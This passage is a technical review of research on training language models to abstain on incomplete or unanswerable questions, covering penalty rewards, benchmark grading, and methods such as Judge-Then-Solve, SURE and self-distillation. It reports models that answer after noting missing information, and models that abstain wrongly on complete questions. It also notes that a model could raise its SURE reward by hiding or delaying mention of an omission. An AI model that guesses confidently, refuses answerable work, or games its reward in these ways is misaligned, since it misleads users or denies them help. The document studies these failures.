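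The size of the penalty for wrong answers also matters. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, with a different penalty in each run. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, and its errors fell below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything, which earns 0 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points under the penalty of 20, so training had failed to find the best policy.

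The trade-off was less favorable on competition mathematics, where Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but abstentions rose to 34.4%, so correct answers must have dropped from about 89% to 63%. The model lost roughly three correct answers for each error it avoided. That exchange is worthwhile under a penalty of 10, but many users would not want it. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors, to 6.25%, and lowered the share of correct answers by only about one point.

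Developers can also reward abstention itself. If abstaining earns r points, the threshold becomes (r + λ) ÷ (1 + λ). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a modest reward for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers in two small models, with little loss of correct ones on multiple-choice questions.

These experiments use questions that have answers, so the model learns to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. This training may not help when a question is missing a premise. If a question omits a dog's weight, a model that assumes a typical weight can be nearly certain of its arithmetic, and its confidence will be above any reasonable threshold unless it takes the missing weight into account.

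### The same incentive in benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize the tests developers use to compare and select models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade each item as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit. A developer who uses scores on such tests to choose between two versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses, even if training never rewarded guessing.

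Their later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet its accuracy was slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, so that a model can guess when errors are free and abstain when they are costly. For a confidence threshold t, the matching penalty is t ÷ (1 − t). (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for a threshold of 75% as 2, and the later one corrects it to 3.)

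They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model had a negative score and would have done better by never answering. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models a similar instruction on school mathematics, medical and science questions, and those models responded to it even less. With penalties as high as 100, they typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. The two studies used different models and questions, but both found that models were too willing to answer even when told the penalty for an error.

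Neither study shows that right-or-wrong grading in benchmarks caused this overconfidence. The calculation proves that guessing raises such a score, but the evidence on how strongly benchmark scores influence a developer's choice of data and training methods is mostly circumstantial.

The argument also fits some kinds of unanswerable question better than others. Kalai and colleagues note that it does not cover ambiguities that depend on what the user meant, such as whether a question about phones concerned landlines. When a question has a false or missing premise, a right-or-wrong grader need not discourage abstention, because it can count "the ladder's length is missing" as the correct answer. This only helps if the test or training set contains such questions.

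### Solvable problems and the ability to spot a missing premise

Training sets for mathematical reasoning usually contain only solvable problems, because automatic grading needs a reference answer. In such a set, claiming that a problem lacks a necessary fact is always wrong and never rewarded, so the model learns to avoid it.

Rewarding only correct answers could make the model less likely to say that a fact is missing, even when it still detects the gap. Or the model could lose the ability to detect the gap, since checking whether a problem is complete never helps it earn a reward. The first effect should be much easier to reverse.

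Some evidence suggests a change in the model's willingness to answer. As described earlier, a two-sentence instruction that supplied no facts about the problems raised Qwen3-4B's abstention on incomplete problems by 28 points. In Mohamadi and colleagues' run with a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300, while it stayed above 95% on hard ones. The model can hardly have forgotten and relearned how to solve easy puzzles in that time, so willingness to answer can change quickly and separately from skill. But all the puzzles were complete, so the run doesn't test whether a model keeps its ability to spot a missing premise.

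### Four models before and after reinforcement learning

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) is the most direct test of solvable-only training. The researchers used two models without instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two with it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained each on DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems drawn largely from mathematics competitions, after setting 300 aside. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a prediction from a separate model instead of a group average, but the incentive is the same. They instructed the models in every prompt to put "I don't know" in the answer box if they did not know the answer, but this reply always earned 0 on solvable problems.

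To test the models, Song and colleagues built Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They created its problems by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite DeepScaleR problems in one of five ways, guided by examples like these.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete key information | Donations double with each kilometer of a race, but the problem no longer gives the race's length |
| Make key information ambiguous | Nadine has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20 |
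| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine produces 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Ask about an unrelated object | Three people share marbles, and the question asks how many a fourth person has |
| Delete the question | The problem gives two sisters' ages and ends with "How?" |

The first two changes leave a problem with underspecified context. The unrealistic condition is closer to a false premise, and deleting the question leaves the user's intent unclear. These changes are generally subtler than removing everything before the final question, as AbstentionBench does.

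Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 problems and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's versions to be truly unanswerable, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so even experts evidently find it hard to tell whether an altered olympiad problem still has a solution. The SUM test set contains only the 246 problems that passed human review, but nobody reviewed the training problems this way, so roughly one in eight was probably faulty.

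After standard training on solvable problems, all four models refused less often on all three test sets: SUM, the mathematics problems in UMWP, and the factual questions in SelfAware. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP, the refusal rate fell from 0.30 to 0.08. Most rates ended at or near zero. The main reduction that Song and colleagues report, more than 80%, must be relative, because the models' average refusal rates started at about 0.2 or lower.

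Those starting rates are low partly because of the scoring. Song and colleagues counted a refusal only if the answer box contained exactly "I don't know," so a model that wrote "cannot be determined" scored zero. AbstentionBench's judge accepts many more wordings, and in the Inspect Evals rerun Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 57% of UMWP's unanswerable questions. Some of the measured fall could therefore be a change of wording, although the responses Song and colleagues quote include real guesses. For example, one problem was altered so that it no longer says the consecutive integers on a blackboard start at 1. The model assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

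In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues tested models that had no suitable software tool and found that they hallucinated tools more often as reinforcement learning strengthened their reasoning.

### The smaller fall in Tülu 3

Tülu's developers also used PPO and rewarded correct answers, but in Kirichenko and colleagues' results this stage lowered average abstention recall only from 0.53 to 0.51 at 8B and from 0.67 to 0.66 at 70B. These are relative losses of about 4% and 1%, compared with 73% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP. *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers' report, describes a rather different recipe.

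| | Song and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 40,007 mathematics problems | 29,946, half of them mathematics | The same |
| Reward for success | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Responses sampled in training | About 205,000 | Up to 100,000 | Up to 400,000 |

Half of Tülu's prompts test whether the model follows a formal instruction, such as a length limit. The reward depends only on whether the response follows the instruction, so a response that abstains and stays within the limit gets the full reward. The other half are mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, and the 8B model already solved 84% of GSM8K's test problems before this stage.

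The prompts may matter more than the difficulty of the problems. Tülu's mathematics prompts begin with several worked solutions, which make "I don't know" an unlikely reply, whereas Song and colleagues' prompts tell the model it can abstain. Training can only discourage responses that the model produces. In the expression a × (1 − a) × p, the push toward answering disappears as a, the probability of abstaining, approaches zero. If this is right, inviting abstention on problems that never reward it discourages abstention more than not mentioning it. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly.

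Tülu's developers normalized the advantages, so the larger reward does not in itself make the training updates larger. The reward's size matters mainly relative to the penalty that PPO applies when a model drifts from its starting point. Song and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 with a reward of 1, while Tülu's 8B run used 0.05 with a reward of 10, so Tülu's penalty was about five times as strong relative to the reward. The penalty was stronger still in the 70B run, though the report gives the coefficient as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. The developers were surprised by how little the 70B model changed from its starting point and thought the low learning rate was probably responsible. They also chose earlier checkpoints over the final ones.

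Training length alone is a poor explanation, since the 70B run could sample about twice as many responses as Song and colleagues' runs, yet its recall fell least. Smaller steps and a stronger pull toward the starting model are more plausible causes.

The two falls may also be more similar than they look. Tülu's figures are averages over all of AbstentionBench, and only four of its 30 subsets contain mathematics or graduate-level science. If every subset counts equally and only those four were affected, a two-point drop in the overall average would mean an average drop of 15 points across them. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge would also miss a shift from "I don't know" to another disclaimer. The Tülu result shows that rewarding correct answers need not reduce abstention much overall, but it does not rule out a substantial drop on mathematics.

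### Replacing a tenth of the training data

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions from SUM and kept everything else the same. On these problems, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. The table shows refusal rates after standard training and after training on this mixture.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM test set |
|---|---|---|---|
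| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

The reward was still 1 or 0, so the improvement came from the data, not from a penalty for errors. People wrote the unanswerable problems in UMWP, so the three larger models had learned more than to recognize o3-mini's style of rewriting. The two instruction-tuned models among them often reached a high refusal rate within 50 steps, after about 5,000 unanswerable examples. This speed suggests that they could already tell many incomplete problems from complete ones. It does not show that a model keeps this ability through standard training, because the runs with the mixture started from the original models, not from ones that had already stopped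 refusing.

When 10% of the problems were unanswerable, the 1.5B model hardly improved on mathematics. At 30%, its average refusal rate jumped to about 0.9 while its accuracy on solvable problems held at around 0.49, so it was able to learn to distinguish unanswerable problems from solvable ones. One possible reason it failed at 10% is that it almost never said "I don't know" to a mathematics problem, so it seldom produced the response that would have earned the reward.

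Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell a little.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
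| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

Each model loses two to four points on average. The largest drops are on AMC 2023, which has only 40 questions, so a ten-point drop is four questions. The five-point drop on GSM8K is more reliable because that test has 1,320 questions.

Larger shares of unanswerable problems cost more, and the reward explains why. Let q be the chance, from the model's point of view, that a problem is unanswerable, and let p be its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Abstaining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q) × p, so abstaining pays when

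p < q ÷ (1 − q)

A model that cannot tell answerable from unanswerable problems can rely only on the overall proportion of each. If 10% of problems are unanswerable, it should say "I don't know" whenever its chance of solving a problem is below 11%. With 30%, the threshold is 43%, and with 50% it is 100%, so answering never earns more reward on average. When half of the problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 and that of Llama from 0.36 to 0.25. Both accuracies remained far above zero, so the models must have distinguished the two types fairly well. The faulty SUM problems presumably lowered accuracy further by rewarding "I don't know" on some problems that had answers.

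Accuracy does not fully measure excessive abstention, because it stays the same when a model refuses a problem it would have got wrong anyway. Excessive abstention is hardest to detect on SelfAware, because Song and colleagues tested only the unanswerable questions. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except mathematics would have scored close to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 0.99. Song and colleagues take the result as a sign that the models recognize the limits of their knowledge. Testing the models on SelfAware's answerable questions as well would show whether that is true.

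Training rewards a bare "I don't know", which gives no reason. On the blackboard problem, the model trained with the mixture noted in its reasoning that two quantities were unknown and that many combinations fitted, but its boxed answer mentioned neither quantity. It would have earned the same reward if it had answered "I don't know" because it doubted its own arithmetic. A boxed answer that named the missing quantity instead of using the fixed phrase would have earned nothing.

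## Noticing missing information and still answering

In AbstentionBench's sliding-ladder problem, s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the ladder's length was missing, then chose option B anyway. To find such cases, Kirichenko and colleagues had their judge read the chain of thought along with the final response. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty, but precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Reasoning models also express doubt about solvable problems, so general doubt is weak evidence that a model has recognized a fault in the question. Later studies looked for a statement of what was missing.

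### The size of the gap

In their main results, Gu and colleagues report abstention at detection, the share of detected omissions that end in abstention. They calculate it by dividing the overall abstention rate by the detection rate, which assumes that a model never abstains without noticing the omission. Five annotators checked 200 abstentions and found no exceptions.

The closed and open models they compared solved most complete questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete ones. R1 Distill Qwen 14B had the lowest rate, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking abstained on 21.1%. The table breaks down how these two models responded to the incomplete questions, and adds Qwen3-4B from Li and Gu's experiment.

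| Model | Omission noted, question not answered | Omission noted, question answered | Omission not noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 18.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8% | 33.4% | 21.8% |

All three models answered between a quarter and a third of the questions after noting that information was missing. However, about two thirds of R1 Distill's failures and 60% of Qwen3-30B's came without any recorded sign that the model had noticed. The test sets may explain why Qwen3-4B noted so many more omissions. Gu and colleagues included the medical dataset MediQ, which Li and Gu left out. Some MediQ questions labeled unanswerable have an obvious answer, so there is nothing for a model to notice.

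Detection is also harder to measure than abstention. Gu and colleagues told their judge that each question lacked information, which may have led it to count vague remarks as recognition. Li and Gu did not tell their judge this, and it sometimes seems too strict. For example, when a physics question asked for "its oscillation frequency" without naming any system, Qwen3-4B wrote that the question did not specify the system, but the judge recorded no recognition. Neither team reports how often its judge recorded recognition for complete questions, so the rate of false detections is unknown.

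In an example from Li and Gu, John goes to physical therapy for six weeks at $125 an hour, but the problem doesn't give the number or length of his sessions. Qwen3-4B noted both omissions and concluded that the cost could not be calculated. It then reasoned that "the problem is presented as solvable" and answered $750, assuming one hour a week. Its final response mentioned this assumption. The judge counted the answer as unsupported, though a user who reads the assumption is better off than one who sees only the figure.

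Ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems narrows the gap between noticing missing information and abstaining. Gu and colleagues trained models with GRPO, giving 1 point for a correct answer to a complete problem or for abstaining on an incomplete one, −1 for abstaining on a complete one, and 0 otherwise. Abstention rose to 52.7% for R1 Distill and 63.6% for Qwen3-30B. After training, R1 Distill detected 64.7% of the omissions, still 12 points above its abstention rate.

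After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-30B still detected missing information more often than it abstained, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The main text gives a detection rate of 77.8%, which makes the gap 14 points, while the results tables give 69.4%, which makes it 6. The published figure for how often the model abstained once it had detected missing information, 91.7%, fits only the lower rate. If the tables are right, ordinary reinforcement learning had nearly closed the gap in this model, and most of its remaining failures were cases where it didn't notice that information was missing.

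### Invented answers and reasoning that reaches no conclusion

A model can fail to abstain without giving an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested five reasoning models on 1,000 unanswerable problems from SUM, with a limit of 10,000 tokens for each. The prompt told the models to make no additional assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem lacked information.

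| Model | Abstained correctly | Invented an answer | Reached no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 22% | 23% | 54% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 17% | 31% |

Every model ran out of tokens more often than it invented an answer. In many of the unfinished responses, the model kept returning to the same sentence of the problem even after stating that the problem lacked information, which Liu and colleagues call *cognitive fixation*. The share of invented answers is probably somewhat overstated, because roughly one in eight of SUM's unreviewed problems can still be solved, and a correct solution would count as an invented answer.

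To test whether the models could have abstained, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed responses at many points and asked for an immediate answer. R1 Distill Llama 8B abstained at least once in 72% of the unfinished responses and 37% of those with an invented answer. But an occasional "I don't know" is not surprising with so many interruptions. At a typical stopping point, the model abstained only 23% of the time in unfinished responses and 8% in those with an invented answer, compared with 70% in responses that went on to abstain correctly. Many of the failed responses showed some tendency to abstain, but it was usually weak.

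They also asked the models at these points to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models explained it correctly in 81% to 99% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the type of failure. But the request reveals that something is wrong with the problem, so it tests whether a model can find a fault it has been told exists. A fairer test would be to make the same request about complete problems and count how often the model invents a fault.

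Fan and colleagues reported in *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) that problems with a missing premise lead to long, circular reasoning. Later measurements support this, though the size of the effect varies. In Gu and colleagues' tests, R1 Distill Qwen 14B wrote 54% more on incomplete questions than on complete ones (2,606 tokens against 1,687), but Qwen3-30B wrote only 7% more. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their chain of thought to identify the missing information. Much of the rest may be wasted, and it gives the model more chances to settle on an assumption.

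### Judging answerability before solving

Gu and colleagues' Judge-Then-Solve method makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it starts solving it. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, eats two slices, and wants to know how many are left. The model first lists what is given and what it needs to find. It then checks for missing information, in this case the total number of slices. Finally, it either writes "ANSWERABLE" and solves the problem, or writes "UNANSWERABLE", after which it must stop reasoning and abstain.

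Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on 1,091 responses in this format, which GPT-5.2 wrote. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward made up of four parts:

reward = format + consistency + task + length

The format part is 1 if the response has the required structure. The consistency part is 1 if the final response matches the judgment. The task part is the reward from the ordinary training described above, and a response receives it only if the format and consistency are right. Leaving length aside, the totals for a correctly formatted response are:

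| Problem | Judgment | Final response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Unanswerable | Abstains | 3 |
| Incomplete | Answerable | Gives an answer | 2 |
| Incomplete | Unanswerable | Gives an answer | 1 |
| Complete | Answerable | Correct answer | 3 |
| Complete | Answerable | Wrong answer | 2 |
| Complete | Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 |

On an incomplete problem, a model receives a lower reward if it detects the omission and answers anyway than if it overlooks the omission. This directly penalizes the gap between detecting missing information and abstaining. The length component of the reward, between −0.1 and 0.1, applies only to failures. It favors shorter responses when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it failed to solve a complete problem.

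The new reward does not make abstention more profitable. If q is the chance that a problem is incomplete and p is the chance of solving it if it is complete, a consistent model earns 1 + 2q on average by abstaining and 2 + (1 − q) × p by answering. Abstaining pays when

2q − 1 > (1 − q) × p

A model that is sure it could solve the complete version should abstain only if q is above two thirds. The task reward alone gives the same condition, so any extra abstention must come from the example responses, the enforced check or the small length term.

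The next table compares the method with the untrained models, a system prompt and ordinary reinforcement learning. The system prompt was an instruction to first check that all the necessary information was available, say if any was missing, and otherwise answer in as few tokens as possible.

| Model and method | Omissions detected | Abstained on incomplete questions | Abstained on complete questions | Complete questions answered correctly |
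|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 92% |
| With system prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% | 90% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 98% |
| With system prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% | 93% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% | 95% |
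| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% | 88% |

Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated the gap between detection and abstention in both models, but it raised abstention much more in R1 Distill. Qwen3-30B detected no more omissions than it did with the system prompt, so its abstention rate could rise by only the seven points that had separated the two. The judgment block may matter little for Qwen3-30B, because a version trained with the warm-up and the length term but not required to judge first abstained on 69.2% of incomplete questions and 1.6% of complete ones.

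Training lowers performance on complete questions more than the published accuracy suggests. Gu and colleagues report that R1 Distill's "correct rate" fell from 91.8% to 86.8% after training, and they describe the trade-off as mild. But that rate excludes questions on which the model abstained. For example, one intermediate version had a correct rate of 89.0% even though it answered only 76.8% of complete questions. Multiplying the correct rate by the share of questions answered gives the approximate figures in the last column, which fall by 12 points for R1 Distill and 9 for Qwen3-30B. Some of the drop comes from models abstaining when they should have answered, and some from wrong answers after shorter reasoning.

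The training problems were mostly mathematical, while the tests also covered history, science and medicine, so the method carries over to other subjects. But all the test questions had underspecified context, and the researchers ran each training configuration only once.

### Penalizing reasoning after the omission is identified

Tsvilodub and colleagues leave the model free to reason as it likes but reduce its reward if it keeps going after identifying missing information. Their reward, which they call SURE, is

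reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) ÷ n

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer to a complete question or an abstention on an incomplete one, and 0 otherwise. A second model checks the n sentences of the reasoning one at a time to find sentence k, the first to state that necessary information is missing. If it finds no such sentence in the first 1,000 tokens, there is no penalty.

Four possible responses to the payphone problem, which omits the opening rate, would earn these rewards:

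| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Notes the missing rate in sentence 10, stops at sentence 12 and abstains | 0.92 |
| Notes it in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and abstains | 0.63 |
| Never notes it and gives a price | 0.50 |
| Notes it in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and gives a price | 0.13 |

As in Judge-Then-Solve, noticing the omission and answering anyway receives a lower reward than overlooking it. A model could therefore raise its reward by not mentioning the omission, or by mentioning it later. Tsvilodub and colleagues anticipated that mentions might come later, but found that the trained models mentioned missing information at about the same point as before training, or earlier. This check would not detect a drop in the share of responses that mention it at all.

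Training with SURE raised abstention recall by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the paper's abstract says 14.7%), lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points, and made the chains of thought 44% shorter. These results come from three models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, trained on questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, about 60% of them unanswerable. A reward for accuracy alone, similar to the one Song and colleagues used for their mixture with 10% unanswerable problems, also raised recall and lowered accuracy by 2 points. Adding a plain length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points. SURE's clearest advantage is thus shorter reasoning with little loss of accuracy, rather than more abstention.

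The average loss of three points may be an underestimate. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, an early version of the SURE-trained Qwen3-4B solved 95% of the answerable problems, while the final version solved only 76%. The other two 4B models declined by similar amounts. Tsvilodub and colleagues do not explain these drops, which are hard to reconcile with the three-point average unless the early and final versions were tested on different questions. On 1,000 other held-out questions, the trained Qwen3-4B had an over-abstention rate of 18.4%. The paper gives no rate for the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of this is due to SURE.

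Of the three training methods, only SURE was also evaluated on other kinds of unanswerable question. It raised the 4B models' average recall on subjective questions and false premises from 0.46 to 0.61, while accuracy on the matching answerable questions stayed at about 0.65. The simpler rewards raised recall further, to 0.73, but lowered accuracy to about 0.57. These results come from roughly 85 questions. They also do not show that training on missing premises helps with false ones, because the training and test data both came from AbstentionBench's full range of categories.

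### Self-distillation from one unanswerable problem

A model that abstains more often when instructed to can serve as its own teacher. Li and Gu made two copies of each Qwen3 model. The frozen teacher received the same two-sentence instruction that had raised abstention in the untrained models. The student received only the payphone problem. Training then repeated three steps ten times:

1. The student writes 32 responses to the problem.
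2. At every token, the teacher reads what the student has written so far, and both copies assign probabilities to the next token.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss for one token is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

loss = Σ student(v) × log( student(v) ÷ teacher(v) )

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and the full loss averages over all the tokens in a response. Suppose the student has just written that the opening rate is missing. It gives 80% probability to a word that begins an assumption and 20% to one that begins a refusal, while the teacher gives 30% and 70%. The loss is 0.8 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.7) = 0.53. If the student moves to 50% for each, the loss falls to 0.09. When both copies would write the same next step of arithmetic,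 the loss is close to zero and the update changes little. The procedure uses no reference answers and no label marking the problem as unanswerable.

| Model | Abstained on incomplete questions | Solved complete questions | Abstained on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% → 64.1% | 84.7% → 83.8% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% → 86.1% | 90.6% → 87.1% | 0.0% → 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% → 85.9% | 92.1% → 89.1% | 0.0% → 2.6% |

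Qwen3-4B gained 158 correct abstentions out of 404 and lost 12 correct answers out of 340. It wrongly abstained on 11 complete questions. Li and Gu report that longer training on the single problem makes wrongful abstention more common on hard science questions, where not knowing the answer can look like missing information. The smallest model did better after four updates than after ten, and it ended below the 69.6% it reached with the instruction alone.

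The payphone problem was an unusually good choice. Li and Gu also trained Qwen3-4B separately on six other unanswerable problems, which they picked by how much the student and teacher initially disagreed. Accuracy on complete and incomplete questions together was 86.6% with the payphone problem. It averaged 83.2% for the two problems with the most disagreement, 81.9% for two in the middle and 67.5% for the two with the least, close to the model's 66.9% before this training. Training on the two middle problems also made the model wrongly abstain on 6.5% and 6.8% of complete questions, about twice the rate for the payphone problem.

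The missing information in the training problem mattered more than the arithmetic. Training produced no gain when the problem included the missing rate, but five short texts without numbers, such as one asking which option someone chose under an unstated rule, raised overall accuracy to an average of 80.7%. However, training on a complete problem about picking apples raised abstention from 47.0% to 60.9%, perhaps because the teacher's instruction adds some caution even when nothing is missing.

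The change spread beyond payphones to history and graduate-level science. But every unanswerable test question lacked necessary information, so the experiment gives no evidence about questions with false premises, outdated facts or unclear intent.

### Training compared with a system prompt

A system prompt achieves much of the same improvement without any training. Kirichenko and colleagues' prompt raised recall with no significant loss of precision. Gu and colleagues' prompt did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning for R1 Distill and slightly better for Qwen3-30B. The gain lasts only while the prompt is in use, and the instructions take up space in every conversation. But an operator can remove the prompt where abstention would be unhelpful, whereas a change to the model's parameters is harder to undo.

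Judge-Then-Solve and self-distillation led to more abstention than a prompt, but also to more wrongful abstention. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, can show whether the trained models became better at telling incomplete questions from complete ones or only more willing to abstain:

d′ = z(share of incomplete questions abstained on) − z(share of complete questions abstained on)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model's d′ rises when it gets better at telling incomplete questions from complete ones, but stays the same when it only becomes more willing to abstain, which raises both shares. In the table, the first percentage in each pair is for incomplete questions and the second is for complete ones.

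| Model and training method | With a system prompt | d′ | After training | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 52.7%, 0.4% | 2.7 | 88.5%, 7.6% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, Judge-Then-Solve | 65.8%, 1.2% | 2.7 | 72.4%, 5.3% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, self-distillation | 74.8%, 0.6% | 3.2 | 86.1%, 3.2% | 2.9 |

Measured by d′, none of the three models distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better after training than with a prompt. The differences in d′ are too uncertain to show that any of them became worse. Qwen3-4B wrongly abstained on only two questions with the prompt, so one more or one fewer would change its d′ noticeably. The formula also assumes normal distributions, which may not hold for questions from several datasets. Still, training seems mostly to have made the models more likely to abstain on any question. Whether that is an improvement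 depends on how harmful an unsupported answer is compared with an unnecessary refusal.

Liu and colleagues tried a compromise, giving the model the instruction only when the problem seems unanswerable. They trained a simple classifier to estimate this from the model's hidden states. When the estimate passes a threshold during the reasoning, the system inserts a warning not to make assumptions and ends the reasoning. On SUM, abstention rose from 17% to 61% for R1 Distill Llama 8B and from 54% to 78% for Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by one or two points. Ending the reasoning without the warning was much less effective and made R1 Distill Llama invent answers more often (33% instead of 28%). The forced stops in AbstentionBench could have had a similar effect.

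The method may add little if the original prompt already strongly encourages abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B with a prompt that told the model to stop and abstain as soon as it found something missing. Accuracy on unanswerable questions was 79.2% with the method and 79.4% without it. The over-abstention rate with the method was 33.3%.

### Whether only the decision changed

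Li and Gu conclude that the models could already detect missing premises and that training changed only how they responded to them. Much of the behavior fits this conclusion. Ten updates on one example could hardly teach a model how to check the premises of history and physics questions. The d′ values also support the conclusion.

By the paper's own counts, this seems to explain most of the change but not all of it. Before training, Qwen3-4B noted the omission in 316 of the 404 incomplete questions but answered 135 of those anyway. After training, it noted the omission in 356 and answered 16, so the share it answered despite noting the omission fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. If only this share had changed, the number of questions where the model noted the omission and did not answer would have risen by about 121. It rose by 159, and the other 38, about a quarter of the increase, came from questions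 where the model had not noted the omission before.

In R1 Distill, recorded detection nearly doubled under Judge-Then-Solve, from 45.3% to 88.7%. A change in the final decision alone cannot easily explain this increase, but the model may not have gained a new ability either. The method makes it list the given facts before solving, so it may have begun to check problems that it used to start solving at once. Recorded detection also depends on what a model writes. A model that fills in a typical value may never mention that the value is missing, while one that abstains has to say what is wrong.

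The claim is weakest for the questions that models still failed. After Judge-Then-Solve, Qwen3-30B showed no sign of noticing the omission in 27% of incomplete questions. Some of these may be mislabeled MediQ items, but for the rest, nothing in the model's behavior suggests that it could have recognized the problem. Such cases are likely to be more common among questions with false premises, because a model often needs outside knowledge to reject them.

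## Whether models give the right reason

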